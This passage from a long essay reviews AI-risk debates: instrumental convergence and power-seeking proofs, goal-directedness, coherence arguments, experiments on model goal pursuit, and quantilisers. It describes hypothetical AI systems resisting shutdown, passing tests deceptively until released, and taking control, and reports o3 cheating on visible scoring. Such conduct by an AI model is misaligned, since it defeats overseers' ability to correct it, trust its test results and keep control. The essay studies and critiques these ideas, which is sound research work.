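Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating an adversary. Yudkowsky thinks this will be hard, and doesn't want a plan's safety to depend on its being easy. Shah agreed that a plan with fewer assumptions would be better if it took no extra work, but he expected it to take much more time and effort. He also said that his argument assumed gradual progress and that he would be much less optimistic if capabilities were likely to jump suddenly.

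Even on Shah's view, developers need some precautions that resemble security work. Suppose they use a detector to stop adversarial systems from developing. At first, nothing is trying to evade the detector, but it still has to be very reliable, because one random failure could let through a system that then resists correction.

### Is machine learning like computer security?

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thinks computer security is a misleading guide to training AI systems. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will soon adapt until it blocks hardly any. But training is a procedure for adjusting numbers, so if a training method produces a system with acceptable values 99% of the time, the procedure won't adapt to defeat it.

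People do attack finished systems, for example by writing prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. Pope replies that these attacks come from users, and that the chatbot doesn't seek out such prompts. Starvation or torture can also drive people to act badly, but people try to avoid both. An AI system with good values might similarly avoid inputs that would make it misbehave, so it wouldn't need to withstand all of them.

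Pope accepts that a bad enough failure would create a real adversary, but he argues that this possibility doesn't make the training process itself adversarial. He thinks researchers should concentrate on not producing hostile systems.

Pope is right that training isn't an opponent, but the process that produced Layzell's radio wasn't one either. Someone who discussed the argument with him agreed that training is neutral but described it as a search for programs that score well. Developers still have to work out what such a search will find, which may be a program that exploits their mistakes.

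Pope's 99% is the share of training attempts that would produce a system with good values. That would be a great achievement, although the hundredth system might still be very dangerous if nobody could tell it from the others. The figure would be less reassuring if it meant that a system behaves well in 99% of situations, because a search for high-scoring plans may lead the system straight to the other 1%.

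Others have defended Pope's view by pointing out how robust neural networks are. Changing one bit of an ordinary program may crash it, while deleting some of a network's connections at random usually does little harm. But tolerating random damage doesn't mean a network can withstand a search for weaknesses. For example, a carefully altered picture can fool neural networks that classify images.

Another complaint is that security researchers normally get credit for a flaw only after demonstrating it, while much of the discussion of AI risk concerns flaws that nobody has demonstrated. Researchers have demonstrated small failures caused by reward hacking. Nobody has demonstrated a catastrophic one, and a demonstration would come too late to be useful.

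### Would a wrong goal give a system a reason to resist?

Searches can produce harmful results by accident, but many people fear something worse, a system that deliberately works against its developers. The usual argument is that if a system can plan, it will generally have a better chance of reaching its goal by staying switched on and having plenty of money, computers and other resources. People who try to switch it off or take away its resources are then obstacles to its goal, even if it doesn't hate them.

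The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this idea, called *instrumental convergence*, in 2012. He argued that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Alex Turner, who later criticised the vocabulary of AI risk, proved a mathematical version of this with Smith and colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. A policy (what the agent does in each state) is *optimal* if it gets as much reward as possible. They ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions, rather than for a particular one.

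In a simpler example than theirs, an agent can let people shut it down, or it can stay on and choose between two outcomes, A and B. Shutdown, A and B are all permanent.

```
          ┌── shut down ──── OFF
START ────┤
          │               ┌── A
          └── stay on ────┤
                          └── B
```

Suppose one outcome is worth 1 point, another 2 and the third 3. There are six ways to assign these rewards:

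| Reward for OFF | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. If it gave the agent nine outcomes to choose from, shutting down would be best in only one case out of ten.

Turner and colleagues proved that this works for any set of rewards. Rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a family of reward functions. If one action leads to at least as many long-run options as another, in a sense they define precisely, then at least as many reward functions in the family favour the first action as favour the second. The version of the theorem they apply to shutdown assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited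 future. An agent that maximised only its reward at the next step might have no reason to keep its options open.

They also define the *power* of a state, which is roughly the best average reward the agent can get from then on, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being switched off gives a power of 1/2. A choice between two permanent outcomes gives 2/3, and a choice among nine gives 9/10.

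One example is the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" screen, but one who stays alive can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones that have nothing to do with the game's normal score. The proof does not require the agent to have a survival instinct.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

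The theorem is about optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have outside simple environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this but expected their main conclusions to generalise.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many other ways of making decisions. The extended result relies on being able to retarget the procedure, as with Flint's robot, for example by changing its reward function. It covers any procedure whose choices depend only on outcomes' expected utility, including one that doesn't always choose the best option.

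This still doesn't show that training will produce such a system. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained policies only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". By 2024, Turner thought AI systems probably wouldn't optimise their reward. If that's right, it removes the most direct reason for applying the theorem to real systems.

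### What does counting goals tell us?

Even if a trained system acted optimally, counting reward functions wouldn't show which one it had. The table of six rewards gives every row equal weight, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues also point this out, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this is a serious problem for anyone using the theorem to predict behaviour. He imagines having to choose between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so there are more bad options than good ones, and most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But his upbringing didn't shuffle his values, so the number of bad options hardly affects how likely he is to rob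 her. If training gives AI systems a reasonable understanding of right and wrong, the number of possible bad goals may also have little effect on how they behave.

He also shows that the count depends heavily on how you describe the situation. Suppose we replace OFF in the example above with a place called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can choose between eight harmless activities, such as different ways of counting sheep. Eight of the ten possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so eight out of ten ways of placing the highest reward would send the agent there. By the reasoning used to predict that it would avoid shutdown, we should now expect it to enter Dreamland.

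Thorstad doesn't suggest that this would fool a sophisticated agent. An agent that wanted to make left shoes would see that none of the eight activities produced any. But this reply relies on an assumption about what the agent's goal concerns, rather than on counting. If the goal concerns the outside world, being shut down and counting sheep are equally useless for achieving it. That seems a better reason to expect resistance to shutdown than the theorem is, but it has to be argued for each kind of system.

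### Power without harm

Having more options also doesn't necessarily mean harming anyone. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a robot is in a room with a vase, and breaking the vase would permanently remove some of the robot's options, so most reward functions favour leaving it alone for now. They conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but said they did not yet formally understand when this would happen.

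Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also found that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that taking power away from people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also prefer having options without doing everything possible to protect them. Tarsney (2025) writes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Gallow accepts that there are some convergent instrumental goals but denies that power is one of them.

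Thorstad thinks people move too quickly between three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would seek power, and the strongest is that they would seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. He gives himself as an example. More money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

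This shows that the strongest claim doesn't follow from the weakest. But Thorstad avoids robbing banks because he has values that count against it, and the disagreement is about whether an AI system would share those values. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot reduced whatever its proxy left out to a minimum. If a system's goal left out people's control over their own lives, even a small benefit from taking that control away could be enough reason for the system to do it.

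Thorstad replies that a goal has to be wrong in a particular way to have this effect. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone wouldn't make it dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed the harm.

He doubts that modern systems will make such a mistake, because language models understand moral questions well. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, a scenario he took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused, saying that this would cause unnecessary harm.

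This suggests that GPT-4o could identify what was wrong with the plan, but it doesn't suggest that a much more capable system would reject a plan for that reason. Thorstad's strongest point is that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal involves an error nearly as large as the argument requires, and that many of the best examples involve very simple systems.

Tarsney describes a more cautious form of the argument. Its first premise is that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals have a "default tendency" to seek it. Getting from this tendency to a catastrophe requires two more premises: that developers will find it hard to remove the tendency reliably before releasing a system, and that superhuman systems seeking power together could do catastrophic harm. The conclusion is that developers shouldn't be extremely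 confident that their system won't seek power.

This requires much less than predicting that the system will probably try to take over. It still depends on the default tendency, which Gallow denies and which Dreamland makes harder to establish by counting. But if a mistake could be irreversible, developers need good evidence that a system is safe, and gaps in a proof that it is dangerous are not evidence of safety.

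### Which conclusions need an adversary?

| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A fault that is very rare in ordinary use may become common | Something selects for states in which the fault occurs |
| Training a system to satisfy a detector may hide its faults | Some faulty versions satisfy the detector and score well |
| Fixing faults one at a time may not be enough | The search keeps finding new ones, or one does lasting damage before anyone can fix it |
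| The system will resist being switched off | It plans, shutdown would interfere with its goal, and nothing it cares about more tells it to accept |
| The system will behave well until it can get away with not doing so | It has a reason to resist, and can tell when people could still stop it |
| The system will take control away from people | It can do so, control would help with its goal, and it gives too little weight to what people would lose |

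The first three conclusions could apply to Layzell's circuits. They are good reasons to search for failures, test systems in unfamiliar conditions and remove assumptions where possible. The last three describe an adversary, so accepting them requires evidence about what a system is trying to do.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence of safety if the system may be acting as an adversary. If Layzell had moved an oscillator to a shielded room and it had kept working, he could have ruled out radio waves as the source of its signal. But a system that knew people were testing it and wanted to be released might pass every test just to get released.

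## Will trained AI systems be goal-directed optimisers?

An AI system can deliberately resist its developers only if it plans and has a goal they might interfere with. In a comment on Turner's *Dreams of AI alignment*, Wei Dai wrote that he expected such systems in the long run. Another commenter, arguing with him, distinguished two claims. The weak claim is that people will eventually have AI systems that complete tasks autonomously. The strong claim is that these systems will have a particular internal structure, in which they choose actions by working out which will best achieve some end. The commenter suspected that the two of them were misunderstanding each other, with Dai amazed that the commenter seemed to deny the weak claim and the commenter amazed that Dai seemed to accept the strong one without an argument.

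The weak claim has already come true. Language models now repair software by reading files, editing them and running commands, with nobody directing each step. But a system can do this without the structure in the strong claim, just as the fast-talking helpline operator can have short calls without thinking about the clock. If a system has only learned good working habits, we have less reason to expect it to find an unfamiliar route to its result when people block the usual one.

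### What reward does to a network

Developers train many systems to get high rewards. Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this isn't a good reason to expect the finished systems to want reward. His argument is based on what a training program does with a reward.

Suppose developers train a robot to pick up litter by giving it a point whenever it drops something into a bin. At first it moves almost at random. When it finally drops a can into the bin, the training program records a point and adjusts the robot's network to make the calculations behind those movements more likely in similar situations. Those calculations may have been about cans and bins rather than points, which the robot may have no way of detecting. After thousands of rounds, the robot may be excellent at collecting litter without representing the score.

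Now suppose the robot finds a button that adds points. A robot that wanted points would keep pressing it. But if this robot never pressed the button during training, nothing strengthened the habit of pressing it. A clever robot might realise that the button would change what it cared about and avoid it, as many people avoid heroin. Turner thinks a system could come to want reward, but you can't infer that it does from its having been trained with reward.

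This is less reassuring when the system can see how it is scored. A language model that writes programs can read the tests and reason about how they work, so training has many chances to strengthen calculations about the score. That may be why OpenAI's o3 cheated much more often on tasks where it could see how the scoring worked.

If training doesn't install a single goal, it may produce many motives, each active mainly in situations like the ones that formed it. Supporters of this view call such motives *shards*. A commenter in the exchange with Dai imagines an agent with two shards, which looks for dogs and takes care of them in some situations and looks for diamonds in others. Sometimes the motives interfere. The agent daydreams about dogs at work, does its job badly, and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have. Given time and the ability to change itself, it would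 want a way of making decisions that avoids this.

Dai asked why the agent wouldn't become an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility function combined both motives. The commenter agreed that a wide range of such agents would become something like this, but considered the conclusion fairly mild because the agent would choose a utility function to suit the motives it already had. If it could foresee that some function would lead it to fill half the universe with tiny dog-like objects and the other half with diamond-like ones, it would reject that function because it had never wanted that.

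Dai replied that the agent might choose badly, since its separate motives need not be very clever, or that competition might force it to become more like an optimiser before it was ready. Dai's most serious objection seems to be that a function that suited the agent might be bad for people. The agent's check protects dogs and diamonds, but people who care about other things are safe only if the agent's motives also cover those things, in roughly the right proportions. The crude picture of a machine with one formula is less plausible if the agent has many motives, but developers still have to get those motives right.

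### Why people might build optimisers anyway

Most of Dai's reasons for expecting goal-directed optimisers concern what people will choose to build. Dai considers himself partly a goal-directed optimiser, and would like a superintelligence to do all the thinking this involves, because a human brain is slow and unreliable. He expects many other people to want the same. Competition may push people into handing over their thinking before they are ready. Developers who don't worry about safety at all may build an optimiser because it is the easiest kind of general AI to stumble upon, or because they have copied the way human minds work. Dai adds that even if no single AI system is a goal-directed optimiser, a larger system made up of people and AIs might be.

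A comment on Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* uses similar ideas to argue that goal-directed AI is a risk. People pursue goals at least some of the time, and they can probably build machines that do it better. Some people will be tempted to build them, and the obvious way for others to compete or defend themselves is to build their own. If nobody has learned to specify the right goals by then, these machines will shape the future in pursuit of the wrong ones.

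Shah thought this was a good argument, but noted that it leaves open solutions other than learning to align goal-directed systems. Another commenter suggested that systems that are not mainly goal-directed could defend people against ones that are, especially if the defensive systems came first.

These reasons show that there will be demand for systems that get results. They support the strong claim only if the structure it describes is the best way to get those results. Someone who wants working software will be happy with any system that reliably produces it, whatever its internal structure.

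Dai's remaining reason does concern the structure. A mind is *reflectively stable* if it would keep its motives after examining them, even when free to change them. Dai's best guess is that a mature general intelligence would be something like a goal-directed optimiser, because that is the only motivational structure we know of that looks anywhere near stable. He doesn't want to overstate how near it is, and he allows that someone may discover a completely different structure that is stable.

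Mixed motives in an AI system might not last. In an example from another discussion, a system makes heavy water on Mondays and Tuesdays and ordinary water on other days. Each part of the system has an incentive to disable the other so that it can make more of its own kind of water. Eventually one may win, or they may agree on a compromise, such as putting 90% of their resources into one kind and 10% into the other, so that neither wastes effort undoing the other's work. Either way, the system would behave more as if it had a single goal. But this assumes that it can rewrite its own motives. People mostly can't, and they often live with conflicting motives all their lives.

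### The gym membership

Dai also gives some weight to *coherence arguments*, though perhaps less than others do. According to these arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences will waste resources, so capable agents will tend to become consistent. The standard example is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one even though together they leave it worse off.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes an assistant program that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades the membership to include morning classes, for $7 a week, and accepts a $1 weekly discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week, can't attend the morning classes, and have nothing that the $5 membership didn't offer.

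To turn this into a full money pump, suppose the gym then offers the original membership again and charges a $1 fee for every change:

| Change | New weekly price | Why the assistant accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic to upgraded | $7 | It treats morning classes as worth more than $2 a week |
| Upgraded to evenings only | $6 | It treats the mornings as worth less than $1 a week |
| Evenings only to basic | $5 | It saves $1 and can use the gym at any time |

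After three changes you have the membership you started with and have paid $3 in fees, and the gym can repeat the cycle. An assistant that gave each morning a fixed value would refuse at least one of these offers. People who use coherence arguments generalise from such cases to conclude that an agent nobody can exploit must behave like an expected-utility maximiser, as if it gave every outcome a number and maximised the expected value of that number.

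Shah objected in 2018 that we can predict almost nothing about what an agent will do from the fact that it is coherent. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and even a stone could count as a perfect optimiser for staying where it is. In Grace's restatement, someone who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up where they began, but the airline hasn't tricked them, because they wanted the trip. The assistant may likewise just enjoy agreeing to things. If any behaviour can be coherent, coherence alone can't imply that a system is dangerous.

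Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but replies that it can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but the agent's actual preferences are what matter. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to change something, so their car will probably move eventually. If the assistant really wants to save you money, it has a similar reason to stop going round the loop. Its makers would also have a reason to fix it, and less wasteful systems might displace it.

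Grace also expects such repairs to leave a system close to where it began. A system that sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and push the world more steadily in one direction, much as a company gets further with one chief executive than with three who keep reversing one another's policies.

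This is logically a good answer to Shah's objection, but Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make predictably inconsistent choices between gambles. It is also unclear whether the arguments apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to behave in certain ways.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step. He pointed out that the theorems people usually cite do not prove that every agent other than an expected-utility maximiser will accept trades that leave it worse off. His main counterexample is an agent with gaps in its preferences. Suppose an assistant has no preference between a gym membership and a swimming pass, and still has none if the gym membership costs a dollar more. No set of numbers can represent these preferences.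 If having no preference meant equal value, the gym membership at either price would equal the swimming pass, so the two prices would be equally good, yet the assistant prefers the lower one.

Without a further rule, someone could exploit such an assistant by getting it to swap the cheap gym membership for the swimming pass, and then the pass for the expensive membership. Thornley's solution is that the assistant never chooses something worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the expensive membership because it had already given up the cheap one, and so would avoid the loss.

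Grace's argument still applies to inconsistent preferences like those in her example, because they are wasteful. But a developer or a competitive market that removed all the waste from a system might end up with an agent like Thornley's, which has no complete ranking of outcomes to maximise.

### Good plans without wants

Some people think it is a mistake to focus so much on what AI systems want. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a language model that seems very safe. The model gives good answers, but it has no wants and no memory between answers, and it can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds.

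A model's owner asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code. The owner reads the program and decides not to run it.

In the story's alternative outcome, the program might have crashed or placed some annoying orders. But one copy of the model might have noticed that the copies were badly coordinated and written code to fix this. Other copies could have improved that code, until a growing mass of programs was pursuing paperclips with great skill. The underlying model would not have changed. It suggested the program because it was good at finding effective ways to get things done, and building an agent is one of them.

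Yudkowsky makes a related point, that the danger comes from "the search being strong and effective at all". If a terrible plan would produce more paperclips, anything that searches well enough for ways to make them may find it, whether or not it wants paperclips. Turner has objected that training produces a system that generates plans, rather than picking plans at random from all those that would work. The system's habits determine which plans it considers.

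The first half of the story has largely come true, as developers now routinely run language models in loops that execute the code the models write. This weakens the argument that a system is safe because the model inside it is not an agent. The second half is much more speculative. A model also learns what its users would object to, and an answer that would alarm its owner is not a very good one. The story still shows that someone could turn a model with no goals into part of a system that pursues one, which is close to Dai's point about larger systems made up of people and AIs.

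### Do models try as hard as they can?

Shah warns in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that people tend to say something pursues a goal when they don't understand how it works. Before anyone understood evolution, the complexity of living things looked like the work of a designer. Once you know that the game-playing system OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, you can make better predictions than "it will try to win", such as that it will probably cope badly with a trick that didn't come up in training, like an opponent standing still to become invisible. Experiments on trained systems are therefore more useful than impressions of how purposeful they are.

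Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully models use their abilities for a goal that somebody gives them. Their measure separates effort from skill:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading was typically off by about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

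Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model measured well enough to reach 17.25 centimetres but its towers averaged 16.8, its goal-directedness would be its actual gain over random choice divided by its possible gain, which is 1.8 ÷ 2.25, or 0.8.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

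The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, so the measure seems to capture something stable about each model. It also differs from skill, since GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

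These results count against the idea that a capable model automatically uses its full abilities on its task. But Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, and a model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing those aims. They tested the models in spring 2025 and left out reasoning models because they kept making up the results of their own actions. Systems that now work on programming tasks for hours may well score higher.

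### Looking inside

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, as it moved through simple mazes towards a goal square. Reflecting or rotating a maze made no significant difference to its performance, so it was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout. It succeeded every time in mazes where it first had to fetch a key and open a door.

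The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When a maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This looks more like a motive tied to a familiar situation than the single-minded pursuit of a goal square.

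Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the model's moves from its internal activity. After the model finished reasoning, these networks predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before it started reasoning, they predicted all of its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model represented something like a plan, although little of it could be read more than a few moves ahead.

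The model may have made some of its wrong moves because it misrepresented the maze, not because it failed to pursue the goal. On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been correct if the maze had matched the map that the researchers decoded from the model. This figure probably overstates how many errors the map explains, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by luck. The researchers also changed the model's choices only when they altered its activity in every layer at once, so they haven't shown that it relies on the information they decoded.

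This is modest evidence for the strong claim. A small model had an internal map, the beginnings of a plan, and actions that mostly fitted both. But the goal came from the instructions and the world was a small grid, so the result leaves open whether a model keeps any goal of its own across tasks.

### Are the errors systematic or random?

If an AI system pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should be consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether models' errors are consistent or scattered. They split the total error into *bias*, the error in a model's average answer, and *variance*, how much its answers differ between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*.

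One way to score a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with four options is to give the chosen option a 1 and the others a 0, do the same for the correct answer, and add up the squared differences. A correct answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. Bias is the same calculation for the model's average answer across attempts, and variance is the average error minus the bias.

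| Answers over many attempts | Average error | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A 10%, B 90% | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and attitudes to safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among a model's attempts at a single question, the longer half varied more than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

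As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to become more random, though that trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right target before learning to approach it reliably. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

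Critics on LessWrong objected to the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that the measure is a share of the error, so a system that hardly ever fails can still have a very high score. In the table, the second and fourth models have the same variance, but the fourth is far more "incoherent" because it is nearly always right. A superintelligence that pursued its aims almost perfectly could also get a high score. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were as incoherent as smaller ones or less so.

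One commenter thought the paper had repeated the mistake McDermott described in 1976, by defining a new quantity, giving it the name of something familiar, and then drawing conclusions about the familiar thing. Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed that the name had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

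The result about longer reasoning holds up better. Models being right more often can't explain it, because they were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, whereas a long one can make almost any of them sound plausible. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers, whoever was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure also combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

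The experiments also did not test the main danger in the case for concern, a proxy objective that differs from what people want. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe that the training objectives matched them reasonably well. Where the objective is wrong, they expect the opposite pattern: as models become more capable, their random errors should shrink, and the error in the objective should make up most of what is left. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important.

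Even a system that really is incoherent could be dangerous. One commenter on RobertM's post agreed that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but noted that it is also far more capable. A civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to a nematode worm than next to a human, even though the worm may be more coherent.

### One goal or many?

In a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, criticised people who think that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He thinks they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. One of its hidden assumptions, he writes, is that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found them to be much more complicated. Amodei believes that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters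 from the text they first learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal.

Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a position that nobody holds, though a contributor to *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, called that accusation false. At least one prominent pessimist, Nate Soares of MIRI, holds a different view from the one Amodei attacked. He expects the first artificial minds to be a mess, with no clear place where a goal is stored and behaviour that depends on how they resolve their internal conflicts. He thinks they will sort themselves out by the time they are fully superintelligent and then act as if they had one goal, but by then they won't let anybody change it. On this view, the mess is part of the problem, because developers can't put the right goal into a system with no clear place for one.

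Another critic of Amodei argued that it doesn't matter whether today's models are psychologically complicated. The critic cited economics, biology and war as evidence that choosing actions for their consequences is extremely effective. On this view, an AI system that never does this to a dangerous degree won't be powerful enough to do what people most want from it, and even if it is, someone else can build a more powerful system that does it to a dangerous degree.

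A third person defended Amodei with the example of an AI agent that writes software. An agent that asked which actions would make the software most likely to exist might notice that taking over the world was one option. But an agent that training had shaped to write code would just start writing. It might understand the argument for taking over the world, find nothing wrong with it, and still not be moved by it, as most people wouldn't be. Experts often work like this, recognising the right move without calculating its consequences. The defender admitted that nobody puts humans on the Moon without calculating consequences, and did not think the argument strong enough to justify building a general AI.

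The critic's first point seems too strong, because plenty of valuable work needs only the second kind of agent. The point about somebody building a stronger system is harder to answer. But much like Dai's, it is a prediction about people and competition, and it gives little evidence about what ordinary training produces.

It is hard to decide between Amodei and Soares by testing current models, since both expect those models to be a mess. Researchers could look for the change Soares predicts by giving agents two conflicting standing instructions and permission to rewrite them. If more capable agents more often turned the two into a single consistent aim and kept to it in later tasks, that would be evidence for Soares. If they kept following whichever instruction suited the moment, Amodei's view would look more plausible.

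## Does optimising less strongly reduce the danger?

Developers can limit how strongly a system pursues a score without knowing whether it has a goal of its own. This gives a way to test the case for concern. If strong optimisation is what makes a wrong goal dangerous, the same goal should do less damage under weaker optimisation, and we should be able to predict roughly how much less.

### Choosing from the top tenth

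Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the best-known way of doing this, the *quantiliser*, in a 2016 paper. The abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an expected-utility maximiser that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a market crash. A quantiliser with the same task would work as follows:

1. Start with a description of ordinary behaviour, such as the trades a human might make and the probability of each.
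2. Rank the trades by the proxy, in this case expected profit.
3. Keep the best-scoring fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour, for example the top tenth.
4. Pick one of these trades at random, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities.

With *q* at one tenth, the quantiliser chooses only from the top tenth of trades, and each of these becomes ten times as likely as in ordinary trading. No kind of damage can therefore become more than ten times as likely. If ordinary trading does $100 of damage to other people on average, the quantiliser will do at most $1,000 on average. In general, a quantiliser multiplies any expected harm by at most 1/*q*.

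This bound holds however wrong the proxy is. The designers need to know how much harm ordinary behaviour does, but not which mistakes they made or how heavy-tailed the errors are.

At the railway junction, the agent wrongly gives a crash the highest score. Suppose the starting probabilities (1% for a crash and 33% for each other outcome) describe how human operators set the switches.

| Fraction *q* | Crash | Both go straight | Average value to people |
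|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimisation) | 1% | 33% | 0.66 |
| 1/2 | 2% | 66% | 0.82 |
| 1/3 | 3% | 97% | 0.87 |
| 1/10 | 10% | 90% | 0.81 |
| 1/50 | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 1/100 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

With *q* at one tenth, people get an average of 0.81, compared with 0.66 from the human operators and 0 from a full maximiser, which always crashes the trains. The agent's goal is the same in every row. Limiting the optimisation helps by the predicted amount, but the best *q* is about a third, and below about 1/27 the agent does worse than the operators. The designers couldn't find the best *q* without knowing how the agent's scores differ from their own.

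*When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, explains two of Taylor's other results. Among all methods that never make an action more than ten times as likely, the quantiliser gets the highest proxy score. A method that makes some action much more likely than that can't offer as good a guarantee, because the designers may have overlooked harm that only that action causes.

The random choice is essential. Suppose an agent instead picks the single action that best combines a high score with a high ordinary probability. At the junction, it would crash the trains every time or never, depending on how much weight the designers gave to ordinary probability.

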